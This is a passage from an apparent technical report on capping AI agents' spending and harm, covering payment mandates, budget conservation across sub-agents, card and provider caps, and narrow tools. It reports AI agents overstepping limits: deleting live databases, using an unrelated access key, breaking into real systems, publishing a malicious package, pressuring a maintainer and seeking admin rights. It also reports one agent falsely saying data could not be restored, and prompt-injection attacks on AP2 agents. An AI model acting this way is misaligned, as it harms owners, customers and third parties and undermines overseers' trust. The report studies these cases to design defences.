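A company could also replace the $1,000 budget with five single-purchase mandates of $200, all tied to the same credential provider. The provider would still need to keep a record, but only of which mandates the agent has used. The total can't exceed $1,000 as long as the provider accepts each mandate only once.

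### A mandate for office chairs

Suppose the company tells its purchasing agent to buy office chairs for at most $200 each and spend no more than $1,000 this month. AP2 can't express this exactly, because none of its standard limits caps the price of one item. The payment limit covers the whole order. If the agent orders five chairs together, that limit has to be $1,000, so one chair could cost $600 and the other four $100 each.

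If the agent orders one chair at a time, the payment limit can be $200. The limit has to cover delivery and tax, so an order for a $190 chair with $25 delivery would fail. AP2's list of permitted goods contains product numbers and an exact quantity, which the agent can't split across several orders. The documentation has a rule for reusing a payment mandate but none for reusing a checkout mandate, so some sellers may require a new checkout mandate for each chair. The tests below assume that sellers accept the same checkout mandate for every chair.

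"This month" needs an expiry date, because the budget field has no period. Unlike the virtual card's monthly cap, the $1,000 therefore doesn't refill.

**A wrong but permitted item.** The user approves a list of product numbers that the agent prepares. Suppose the agent includes a bar stool by mistake and the user misses it among forty products. When the agent orders the stool for $150, the order passes the seller's and the credential provider's checks. It would also pass Visa's comparison of amount and seller. A list of two or three exact models would be easier to review, but the agent might then find nothing in stock.

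A permitted seller might persuade the agent to pay $199 for a listed chair that costs $90 elsewhere. Every check would pass, and five such purchases would waste $545. AP2's design allows for an agent choosing badly and relies on the mandate to limit the loss. The mandate does limit the loss if the seller influences the agent after the user has signed. If the manipulation comes earlier, the mandate may contain a higher limit than the user wanted, and the verifiers will enforce it.

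Suppose the company needs one chair, but the seller's confirmation gets lost and the agent orders again. Resending the first closed mandate should fail, because that mandate contains the hash of the first order. But the agent can sign a new closed mandate for a new order, and if the payment mandate allows repeat payments, the company could end up with five chairs.

Without that permission, the agent should use the payment mandate only once. AP2 makes the agent's own software responsible for this by requiring it to wait for a signed rejection before trying again. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. A company that wants a hard limit should therefore ask whether its credential provider refuses a second purchase, and should keep the agent's signing key in ordinary code that the language model can't control.

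### What security tests have found

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested prompt injection in a purchase with the user present, using four agents as the shopper, seller, payment processor and credential provider. According to Aviv and colleagues' summary, malicious content could change how the shopping agent ranked products and could make it leak user data, even though the mandates were signed. They also report that a separate study of version 0.1 found ways to reuse mandates or attach them to other transactions without detection. Version 0.2 added protection against such reuse.

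For version 0.2, Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats across five ways of arranging the agents and their tools, and rated eight as high-risk in at least one arrangement. They then built their own test system and gave five demonstrations that covered all eight.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing at most $50 but ended up approving a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on the payee. The seller charged $80, 60% more than the original limit, and all the signatures were valid. The researchers recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, point out any missing payee restriction and reject a maximum above the user's stated limit. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) also proposes a defence for AP2.

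The other four demonstrations had these outcomes:

- A competing seller used functions reserved for the credential provider.
- One seller obtained a payment token belonging to another seller's customer.
- A purchase fell back to version 0.1 and lost the newer protections.
- A fraudster used a stolen card without the usual extra identity check.

A correct limit on the amount would still cap each payment in these cases, but it wouldn't ensure that the right person paid or that the right company received the money.

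The demonstrations show what can go wrong in systems with particular weaknesses, but not how often it would happen, and they didn't test whether a card network or issuer would have stopped the payment. The risk ratings are more reliable than one person's judgement, because eight outside raters each rated a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original severity band.

Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner to help companies find these weaknesses. It found 14 of the 18 threats that applied to four of the arrangements in their test system, so a clean scan would be weak evidence that a deployment is safe, especially since the researchers built both the scanner and the systems it scanned.

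### Who bears a loss that stays within the limits

If the agent buys the wrong stool within its mandate and the seller won't take it back, the company would usually have to show the card issuer that the payment was unauthorized.

The $50 limit on liability for US credit cards covers only unauthorized use, which Regulation Z restricts to use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A company that signs a mandate gives its agent actual authority to buy within it. If a planted instruction took a purchase outside that authority, the agent might still have apparent authority, which depends largely on what the other side could reasonably believe. A valid mandate might therefore help the seller or the issuer more than the company.

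Regulation E covers US consumers' debit cards and bank accounts, but not business accounts. Under its official commentary, a consumer who gives another person access to an account is liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. If courts treat software the same way, users will be liable for their agents' mistakes until they notify the bank.

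Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. The provider must generally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and more if the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. UK rules are similar, with a limit of £35. An agent's purchase within a signed mandate probably counts as authorized, although the provider can't always prove consent just by showing that somebody used the card.

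The directive also gives consumers eight weeks to claim back some authorized payments that a seller initiated. The refund applies only if the consumer did not approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A consumer who set a $200 limit in an open mandate could reasonably have expected a $195 charge. Providers can also exclude many of these protections for business customers, except businesses with fewer than ten staff and low turnover in countries that treat them as consumers. The company of twenty is too large for that exception.

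Open mandates may conflict with another European rule, which generally requires a customer's authentication of an online payment to be linked to a specific amount and payee. A user who signs an open mandate may not know either one. Mastercard says it does not claim that its specification complies with this rule.

The UK also requires banks to reimburse many people who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. That scheme doesn't cover card payments, and it is unclear how it would apply when a fraudster deceives an agent instead of a person. Stablecoin payments offer even less protection, because the network has no card issuer to reverse them, so the user depends on the seller for a refund.

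The networks have so far promised better evidence for disputes. Visa says its records will make purchases easier to track and disputes easier to manage. Fourez says Mastercard's audit trail will help resolve disputes "quickly and fairly", but the specification does not cover dispute resolution. AP2 explains how to verify mandates and receipts in a dispute but leaves the procedure to others. None of these documents commits a network to refund a purchase that the mandate allowed but the user regrets. The company should therefore assume it could lose the full $1,000 of its chair mandate.

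## Holding the total when several agents spend

Suppose the purchasing agent starts eight sub-agents, each handling part of its task, and the company tracks the $40 daily model budget in the agents' own software. If each sub-agent gets a copy of the $40 cap, together they can spend $320 a day. If the purchasing agent instead gives each one $5, they can spend only $40. If every sub-agent starts eight helpers of its own and the $40 cap is copied again, the helpers alone can spend $2,560. Teams can also be far larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of a report by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a July 2026 incident during OpenAI's testing in which about 1,200 agents took part.

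### Dividing a budget

The total holds if every agent follows a conservation rule: what it hands out, plus what it spends itself, may not exceed what it received. If an agent receives *B*, spends *c* itself and gives its sub-agents *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, then

*c* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *B*

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule bounds the whole team's spending. The proof starts with agents that have no sub-agents, each of which spends at most its own budget, provided something stops it at that limit. An agent one level up spends *c*, and its sub-agents spend at most *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, so together they stay within *B*. The same step applies at every level up to the top.

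For example, the purchasing agent could keep $8 of its $40 and give each of the eight sub-agents $4. A sub-agent could then spend $1 itself and give two helpers $1.50 each. Software can check such a plan before the first model call because it needs only the budgets, not the eventual costs. Retries have to come out of the same budget as first attempts.

A rule that no sub-agent may have a higher limit than its parent is weaker than conservation, though easily mistaken for it. Eight sub-agents with $40 each would satisfy the rule even if their parent's limit were $40, because it doesn't restrict their combined spending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out this gap in AIP, a system of signed credentials that agents pass to one another. A credential can carry a dollar ceiling that shrinks as agents pass it on, but the ceiling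 applies to each credential separately, so other software has to add up the spending.

Zhu and Wang also consider an agent that works for two others. If two sub-agents ask the same reviewer to check their work, and both send it a reference to the same $5 allowance, the reviewer's software will show $10 if it adds the references together. To prevent this, the software has to identify each allowance, count it once and remove it from the giver's balance in the same step that adds it to the receiver's.

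Dividing a budget among sub-agents can leave one short while others have money they don't need. If one sub-agent needs $7 and the other seven need $2 each, the first runs out at $5, even though the team needs only $21 in total. The purchasing agent can hold back a reserve and collect unused money as sub-agents finish, although the first sub-agent may have to wait for it.

A shared pool avoids the waste, but one agent can use most of it. Khan ran four sub-agents on a shared pool of five cents. They got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, first come, first served, and spent four cents in total. A sub-agent stuck in a loop could use up a shared pool before the others had done any work, so each sub-agent also needs its own maximum.

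### When several agents read the same balance

Sub-agents that share a pool can overspend it in the same way as one agent's simultaneous calls. If the pool has $10 left and three sub-agents all check the balance before any of their $4 calls is recorded, they can spend $12. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on whether one agent's spending is recorded before another agent checks the balance.

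Each sub-agent's decision was correct given the balance it saw. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves more generally that separate checks can't protect a shared total, even if each one is right. Either each agent needs its own share of the budget, or one piece of software has to approve all the spending.

Khan's parallel calls overran their cap in a test of delegation, in which three sub-agents each had one call to make. Khan ran the faulty program and three better designs 30 times each. Amounts are in thousandths of a cent.

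| Design | Cap | Runs over the cap | Calls allowed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock (Python) | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Python) | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Divided budget (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Divided budget (Rust) | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |

Both locked counters reserved each call's estimated maximum cost before the call was sent. The divided budget relied on a feature of the Rust programming language that stops a program from copying a value or using it again after handing it over. An ordinary counter with a lock held spending to the cap just as well. Rust's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the protection. Khan wrote three versions of the mistake in Rust, and the compiler rejected all of them. Mistakes in delegation account for 11 of the 110 entries in Khan's catalogue of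 budget problems.

In the third row, dividing the budget of 60 gave each of the three sub-agents 20, less than the estimated maximum of 31 for a call, so the software refused all three calls before sending them. With the same 60, the shared counter let one sub-agent finish.

The last row is weaker evidence than the others. Khan used a much shorter prompt there, and each call cost only 1, so three calls could not have exceeded the cap even without a lock. The lock still worked, allowing one reservation and refusing the other two.

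Khan also varied the cap and found that the faulty program overspent only when the cap was below 69, the cost of all three calls. A company that tests its agents with a generous budget may therefore never see the race. It should test with a budget that covers some of the simultaneous calls but not all.

A team of agents can exceed a shared limit even when the agents can see how much the team has used. Heng tested teams of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) that were allowed 20 commands in total. With no enforcement, the teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times the allowance. When the agents could see the current count, they still exceeded it in four runs out of five. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20.

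Average progress on the task did not fall when the software enforced the limit, but five runs are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The result for the visible count also comes from one task, and other models might do better. Heng thinks a manager agent that watches the budget cannot replace enforcement, because the manager is another model acting on partial information.

### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines the conservation rule with other terms of delegated work. It opens with a report of a four-agent research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The report is secondhand, so it is weak evidence for the exact sum. A shared cap of $40 a day would have limited the cost to $440.

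Their contract has seven parts, written *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ):

- *I* describes the inputs the agent accepts.
- *O* describes the output it must produce, including a minimum quality.
- *S* lists the tools and skills it may use.
- *R* sets a limit on each resource, such as model tokens, web searches or dollars.
- *T* sets the start time and the longest permitted duration.
- Φ lists the conditions for success, with a weight for each.
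- Ψ lists the events that end the contract regardless of success.

A contract starts as a draft and becomes active once resources are available. It then ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled. Reaching the limit on any one resource ends the contract, so an agent can't make up for too many web searches by using fewer model tokens.

An agent with a contract can issue subcontracts, as long as their limits add up to no more than its own. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% for coordination and surprises. With a 10% reserve, the purchasing agent would keep $4 and give eight sub-agents $4.50 each. It could instead divide the money by the expected difficulty of each task, or let sub-agents request amounts up to a ceiling. Unused money returns to a common pool.

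A monitor outside the model adds up usage after each action and stops the agent when the total reaches a limit. Ye and Tan acknowledge that a single high-usage call can still push the total past the limit, as can happen with any counter that acts after the call.

Ye and Tan tested delegation with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer working on 50 topics. The three agents' budgets could total at most 100,000 model tokens, and the researcher could make six web searches. They report no violations of the conservation rule in the 50 trials. This means the software never handed out more than the total, which is fairly easy to guarantee.

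An agent can exceed its share even when the team stays within its total. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the three agents' budgets had added up to the team's full 100,000 and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the team would have used 116,000. The agents also worked one after another, so the test provides little evidence about several agents spending at once.

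The best-known result, a 90% cut in model tokens, comes from a different experiment, in which one agent wrote Python code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. Each pair of agents attempted every problem once with a contract and once without.

| Measure | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
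| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token limit probably had little to do with the saving, because the agents with a contract used only 7% of it on average. They also had half as many rounds, a limit on model calls, and prompts that showed how much of the budget remained. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. A company that added a 50,000-token limit and changed nothing else might save very little.

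The average without a contract also depends heavily on a few runs that used very large numbers of tokens. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the runs varied, was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average. A company whose agents seldom get stuck would probably save less than 90%.

Of 70 problems, the agents solved 42 without a contract and 37 with one. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out that the contract reduced the number solved. The original number of rounds may have allowed the agents to solve a few more problems.

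Two smaller experiments tested single agents. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with quality targets and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, without a significant change in quality. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with more time and a higher reasoning setting solved 86%, compared with 70% for those with the tightest limits. The tightest limits allowed 30 seconds, and 26% of attempts under them ran out of time.

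All four experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, two small Google models from 2025. The results support limits on revision and retry loops, but the size of the saving depends on the model, the task and how badly the agents behave without limits. When Khan later tested the Agent Contracts software with checks before each call, it kept to the cap, as did the ordinary locked counter.

### Charging every agent above the spender

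Zhang's Agent libOS charges each use of a resource to the agent that uses it and to every agent above it. Suppose the purchasing agent has a $40 limit, one of its sub-agents has a $10 limit, and that sub-agent's helper has a $5 limit. Before the helper makes a call that could cost up to $1, all three must have at least $1 left. The system adds the cost of the call to all three totals.

The purchasing agent's total includes everything that the agents below it spend, so the limits of its eight sub-agents can add up to more than the $40 overall cap. If each has a limit of $10, any of them can take on a larger task, but the team still stops at $40. This leaves less money unused than giving each one a fixed $5.

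Agent libOS also offers a quick check that doesn't reserve any money. Two sub-agents could both pass this check against the same remaining dollar, so agents that spend at the same time need to reserve money first.

The dollar amounts in this example are a simplification, because Zhang says the counters for model calls track calls and tokens, not money. Other counters track resources such as data transferred and computing time. One counted call can include several attempts to reach the provider, which may bill for more than one of them. An owner who wants a dollar limit has to apply prices to these counts and allow for the extra attempts.

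### When nobody knows whether an action took place

If a payment request gets no reply, the payment may still have gone through. Zhu and Wang show how returning the money to the budget after a fixed wait can break the cap when several agents share that budget.

In their example, a coordinator may make two payments and gives one each to workers A and B. The steps are as follows:

1. B makes its payment.
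2. A sends a payment request, and the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator decides that A has failed, takes back A's payment and gives it to B.
4. B makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments under a limit of two. If each payment is $200, the company has spent $600 from a budget of $400. The coordinator never handed out more than it held, so checking the conservation rule at each handover would not have caught the overspending.

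Agent libOS returns the reserved amount only if it can establish that the action never started. If the action may have happened and no better measurement is available, it charges the maximum. It doesn't treat a timeout as evidence that nothing happened. It can request a receipt from the provider if somebody has set up that connection.

Zhu and Wang's design applies the same principle across several machines. It records every dollar as available, moving between agents, reserved, uncertain, spent or permanently given up, and these six amounts must always add up to the amount originally issued. Money stays uncertain until the receiving system confirms the payment, or proves that the payment did not happen and blocks the old request from taking effect later, or until the company gives the money up.

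Each request also carries a unique number so a receiving system can recognise a repeat. If A sends the request again with the same number, the seller can return the first result without taking a second payment. This works only if the seller stores the numbers and checks them.

This caution means that failures use up the budget. If ten model calls with reservations of $0.60 each get no reply, the company loses $6 of its $40 allowance for the day, even if the provider billed nothing. An owner can recover the allowance by checking the provider's records, but should not let the agent decide that the calls failed.

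If two offices lose contact and each can still spend the same last $10, they could spend $20 between them. Zhu and Wang prove that an office can safely keep spending while out of contact only from money set aside for it beforehand. It may therefore have to stop while the other office still has money left.

The budget held in every case examined, both in mathematical models of limited size and in two programs that were deliberately crashed at different points. The tests did not include a live business, and the result depends on every payment passing through the system that enforces the rules.

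### Agents that can create cards, keys and sub-agents

When spending limits apply per card, an agent that can create new cards can raise its own total limit. Stripe's default limit is $500 a day for each new card, so an agent that creates ten cards could spend $5,000 a day.

Stripe can limit total spending across all of a cardholder's cards. If the purchasing agent's cardholder record has a limit of $1,000 a month, the agent can't raise that total by creating more cards. If a card and its cardholder have different limits, the stricter one applies.

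But a company can also let an agent create cardholders, as Stripe explains in its guide to cards for agents. An agent with that permission could create a second cardholder with another $1,000 limit, then a third. The cap has to apply to something the agent can't create more of, such as the company's prepaid card balance or a single total on the server that approves purchases.

If an agent can create access keys for a model service, a limit on each key doesn't bound its total spending, but a limit on the project that contains the keys does. If it can also create projects, the cap has to cover the whole organisation. An agent with an email address may be able to open accounts at other services, each with its own allowance. If it has to pay for all of them with one virtual card, the card's monthly cap limits their combined cost.

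A $5 cap on each sub-agent doesn't limit total spending unless there is also a limit on how many sub-agents an agent can start. If all the sub-agents share one spending cap, their number matters less for spending, but a large number of them can still send more emails or change more records.

If an agent doesn't need to create cards, removing its permission to do so is simpler. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide to connecting AI applications to a Stripe account, says a user can grant different permissions for live accounts and sandboxes (test accounts). A company could let an agent create cards in a sandbox but not in the live account.

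Several agents can also make the delay in Stripe's cardholder totals more expensive. One agent might struggle to place eight orders within the 30 seconds that a total can take to update, but eight agents could each place one. With a $1,000 monthly cap and orders of up to $200, the earlier formula gives

$1,000 + (8 − 1) × $200 = $2,400

before any amounts that sellers add later. Making each agent wait a minute between purchases doesn't prevent this, because each one makes only one purchase. The company needs one waiting rule for the whole group, or an approval server that reserves money from a single total.

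### Why caps at separate providers add up

A provider can count only the spending that passes through its own service. If the company sets a $40 daily cap at each of three model providers, its agents can spend $120 a day without any provider recording more than $40. Khan notes that providers' caps are harder for the customer's own software to bypass, but can't enforce a total across several providers.

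Some companies set up their agents to switch providers when one fails. If the software treats a refusal for lack of budget like any other failure, a runaway agent will use up the first provider's cap, move to the second and then to the third. The software should recognise a budget refusal and stop.

The company could instead divide the $40 into caps of $20, $12 and $8. No provider then needs to track spending at the others, and the total can exceed $40 only if a provider overshoots its own cap. But if the first provider has an outage, the agents have only $20 left for the day.

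Alternatively, the company could send all model calls through its own proxy, which would reserve the cost of each call from one $40 budget. The agents could then use whichever provider was available. The proxy needs up-to-date prices for all three providers, because the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. The company should also keep the providers' caps in case somebody steals a provider key. If those caps stay at $40 each, the company's normal limit is $40 a day, but it could lose $120 if the proxy fails to count spending or somebody bypasses it.

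## Dealing with the harm one allowed action can do

With one proxy and one approval server, the company can hold all eight sub-agents to $40 a day in model use and $1,000 a month in card purchases. But any one of them can still empty the stock database with a single command. More accurate counting wouldn't prevent this, because the command stays within every limit.

### Why a lower limit does not bound the loss

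The argument has four steps:

1. A numerical limit restricts how many actions an agent takes or how much of a resource it uses.
2. To turn that quantity into a maximum loss, the owner has to know the most that one unit can cost, which is the *h* in the basic inequality.
3. For some actions, nobody knows the most that one can cost.
4. Any limit above zero allows at least one of these actions, so it doesn't bound the loss.

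Whatever figure the owner names, whether $10,000 or $1 million, an allowed action might cost more. Step 3 relies only on this, not on the harm being infinite. A company can't lose more than it owns, but it had that ceiling before it set any limits, and whatever it can't pay falls on its creditors, its customers and anyone else its agent has harmed.

A lower limit can still make a serious loss less likely. If one email in 10,000 does serious damage, an agent that sends 200 a day has about a 2% chance of sending a damaging one each day. Limiting it to 20 a day lowers that chance to about 0.2%. These figures hold only if the damaging emails are random mistakes. If an attacker has planted an instruction in a supplier's message, the agent's next email may be the harmful one, however low the limit.

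### Five actions that cost little or nothing

A command that deletes the stock records might take 200 model tokens to write, which costs half a cent at $25 per million. If four employees then spend a week recounting the stock, at $1,000 each, the company loses $4,000 in wages alone, or 800,000 times the cost of the command.

A single email can also disclose a secret. If the agent tells a supplier the highest price the company would pay, the supplier can raise its quotes for years. That email counts as only one message toward the limit, and nobody can make the supplier forget the price. A limit on outgoing data would not help either, because the secret is only a few characters long.

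A contract may require no payment on the day it is signed. If the agent accepts a three-year supply agreement at $2,000 a month, the company could owe $72,000. The card's $1,000 cap would block the monthly payments, but that wouldn't cancel the debt. The company might argue that the agent had no authority to sign, but the outcome would be as uncertain as in a dispute over a payment mandate.

Some purchases are cheap but dangerous. A faulty $25 phone charger could start a fire in the stockroom. Lowering the limit on each purchase from $200 to $25 would still allow the charger, and a limit low enough to exclude it would also exclude most office supplies.

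A leveraged trade lets a trader control a large position with a much smaller deposit. Suppose the agent deposits $500 and sells $10,000 worth of paper-pulp futures, betting that the price will fall. If the price doubles, the company loses $10,000, twenty times its deposit. A broker will usually close the position before then, but the price can jump too suddenly for the broker to do so. If the agent instead buys an option for $500, it can lose at most $500 on the option. A spending cap therefore bounds the loss on some financial products but not on others that need the same initial payment.

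### Payments, debts and harm to other people

The contract and the futures trade create debts, which the agent's budget doesn't count because the company pays them later from its bank account. To limit such debts, the company could make the agent place all its orders through software that reserves their full price, including orders on invoice. It would also have to tell its suppliers to reject orders that arrive any other way, because the software can't count an order that the agent sends by email.

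Harm to third parties may never appear in the company's accounts. If the agent sends a customer's home address to a stranger, the customer bears the harm, and the company pays only if the customer complains and wins compensation. A company that sets its limits at what it can afford to lose may judge its own finances correctly and still expose other people to losses they can't bear and never agreed to risk.

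### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze on changes to the live system. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

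Lemkin's bill was unrelated to the damage. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had already spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan. A $100 cap would have stopped the agent before the deletion, but only by stopping all its work. The agent could just as easily have deleted the database on its first day, with most of the $100 left.

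In April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. The founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the agent hit a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Using an access key from an unrelated file, the agent sent a single request to the hosting company, Railway, and in nine seconds erased the database and the backups stored with it.

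PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. The next morning, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether he would get the data back.

Railway did recover it, Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the company's blog, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane lists the lack of a rate limit on deletions among Railway's failings, but even a limit of one a year would have allowed this deletion.

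### Unauthorized access during security tests

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests where their task was to find hidden information on simulated networks. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that affected real organisations.

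In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose login credentials the model collected and used to get further into the company's systems. Publishing the package was free. Mythos 5 had earlier tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account, failed, and found a free route instead. In effect, a spending budget of zero didn't stop it. A limit of one upload wouldn't have helped either, because a single upload reached all 15 systems.

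In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact it found. A limit on data transfer would probably not have blocked a few hundred rows, because they take up so little space.

A rate limit or total cap had the best chance of preventing harm in the sixth run, where an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. With a limit of 50 targets, the model would probably not have found that company, although the company could have been among the first 50.

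The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

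The actions averaged fewer than five a day over four days, so any rate limit that left the agents able to work would have allowed these actions. One accepted change could have reached everyone who installed the project. AISI wrote that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' security filters, and it doesn't know how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use.

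| Case | Harmful actions | Price of acting | Damage | Limit that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Number not reported | Not reported | Live business records deleted, later recovered | No deletions of live data |
| PocketOS, 2026 | 1 request | None reported | Bookings missing for over 30 hours, later recovered | No deletions of live data |
| Anthropic: package | 1 upload | Free | Ran on 15 systems; one company's credentials taken | No uploads |
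| Anthropic: database | 4 runs | None reported | Credentials taken; several hundred rows exposed | No connections to outside systems |
| Anthropic: scan | About 9,000 targets scanned | None reported | One company's application compromised | Perhaps a low cap on targets |
| AISI | 19 actions in 10 runs | None reported | No resulting harm found | No posts or messages to outsiders |

### Charging actions by their estimated harm

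A company could instead use a ledger like Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's, which adds up the estimated harm of each action and limits the total. The limit applies only to the estimates, so the actual harm could exceed it.

How far the real loss can exceed that sum depends on the worst estimate. If no action does more than λ times the harm the ledger charges for it, then with a budget of *B*

total loss ≤ λ × *B*

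A budget gives an owner a known limit on losses only if the owner knows how far the ledger can underestimate the harm an action does. With a $5,000 budget and estimates that are at most three times too low, the loss can't exceed $15,000. But if the ledger charges $5 for an email that can place a $30,000 order, that estimate is 6,000 times too low, and the limit rises to at least $30 million.

Current models make large errors on a simpler version of this task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something, based on their names, descriptions and input formats. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. When the model classified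 ten difficult tools ten times each, it labeled five of them inconsistently.

Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on everyday ones may be lower. However, the tool descriptions were honest, whereas an attacker could write a misleading one. The software also labels each tool, not each use of it, so deleting one stock entry gets the same label as deleting them all.

A scale with a highest score also can't distinguish between harms that exceed its top level. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a model that graded harm from 0, for a reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Anthropic used the scale to compare coding sessions, not as a budget. If a budget used this scale, an action that bankrupted ten companies would use up no more of the budget than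 an action that bankrupted one.

The agent's persistence makes the problem worse. When the ledger blocks an action with a high charge, the agent may look for a route to the same goal with a lower charge, and some routes will have low charges because the ledger underestimates their harm. The owner can prevent this for known dangers by setting their charges above the whole budget, which is the same as banning them.

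### Tools that can do only small things

Since no limit above zero bounds these losses, the company has to reduce the harm one action can do. The most direct way is to replace a general tool with a narrower one. If the agent issues refunds through a tool that rejects refunds above $50, *h* is $50, and a limit of 20 refunds a day bounds the loss at $1,000 a day. The company can also make the tool send refunds only to the card used for the order, which stops an attacker from redirecting the money.

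The stock database could have a similar tool that lets the agent change the count of one product by at most 100 units, instead of letting it run any database command. A wrong change could still lead staff to reorder goods they already have, but one command could no longer wipe out the records.

Narrow tools take time to write, and staff have to handle whatever falls outside them, such as an $80 refund. The agent might also split that refund into two of $40, so the tool should check the total refunded on each order.

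The main weak point is any other route to the same system. PocketOS had created the access key to manage web addresses and relied on it being limited to that, but the key could also delete databases. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict its keys. Abdelwahab says narrower keys were available, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest option produced a key with too much access.

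The agent also should not choose its own permissions. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt.

### Deletion that can be undone

If the software hides deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, a mistaken deletion causes no permanent loss as long as somebody notices and restores the records within that time.

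The period for undoing an action has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the harm. Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed at once, but a company whose office is empty for 60 hours over a weekend might not have noticed until after the period had ended.

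Undoing a deletion also doesn't reverse the disruption before the data is restored. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but the rental companies had already gone without it that Saturday. To estimate *h* for a recoverable deletion, the company should therefore add up what it and its customers would lose during the longest likely outage.

Storing deleted data costs money, and it can be awkward if a customer has asked the company to erase their details. It can also confuse people who still see the data and think the deletion failed. In the Railway support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported a failed deletion and kept repeating it, because the data was still visible during its 48-hour wait. An agent could get stuck in the same way and spend its model budget on retries.

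A delay before deletion protects data only if it covers every route the agent can use to delete it. Railway's website already had a 48-hour undo period when the agent deleted the PocketOS database, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and to the deletion of backups. The agent must also be unable to empty the recycle bin, and the company needs a way to reverse changes as well as deletions, because an agent can do damage without deleting anything, for example by setting every stock count to zero.

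The owner shouldn't ask the agent whether recovery is possible. Replit's agent said it wasn't, and Lemkin would have lost his data if he had believed it.

### Email only to known addresses

If the purchasing agent can email only addresses on a staff-approved list, and can't edit that list, a planted instruction can't make it email a stranger. The drawback is that someone has to add each new supplier before the agent can ask it for a quote.

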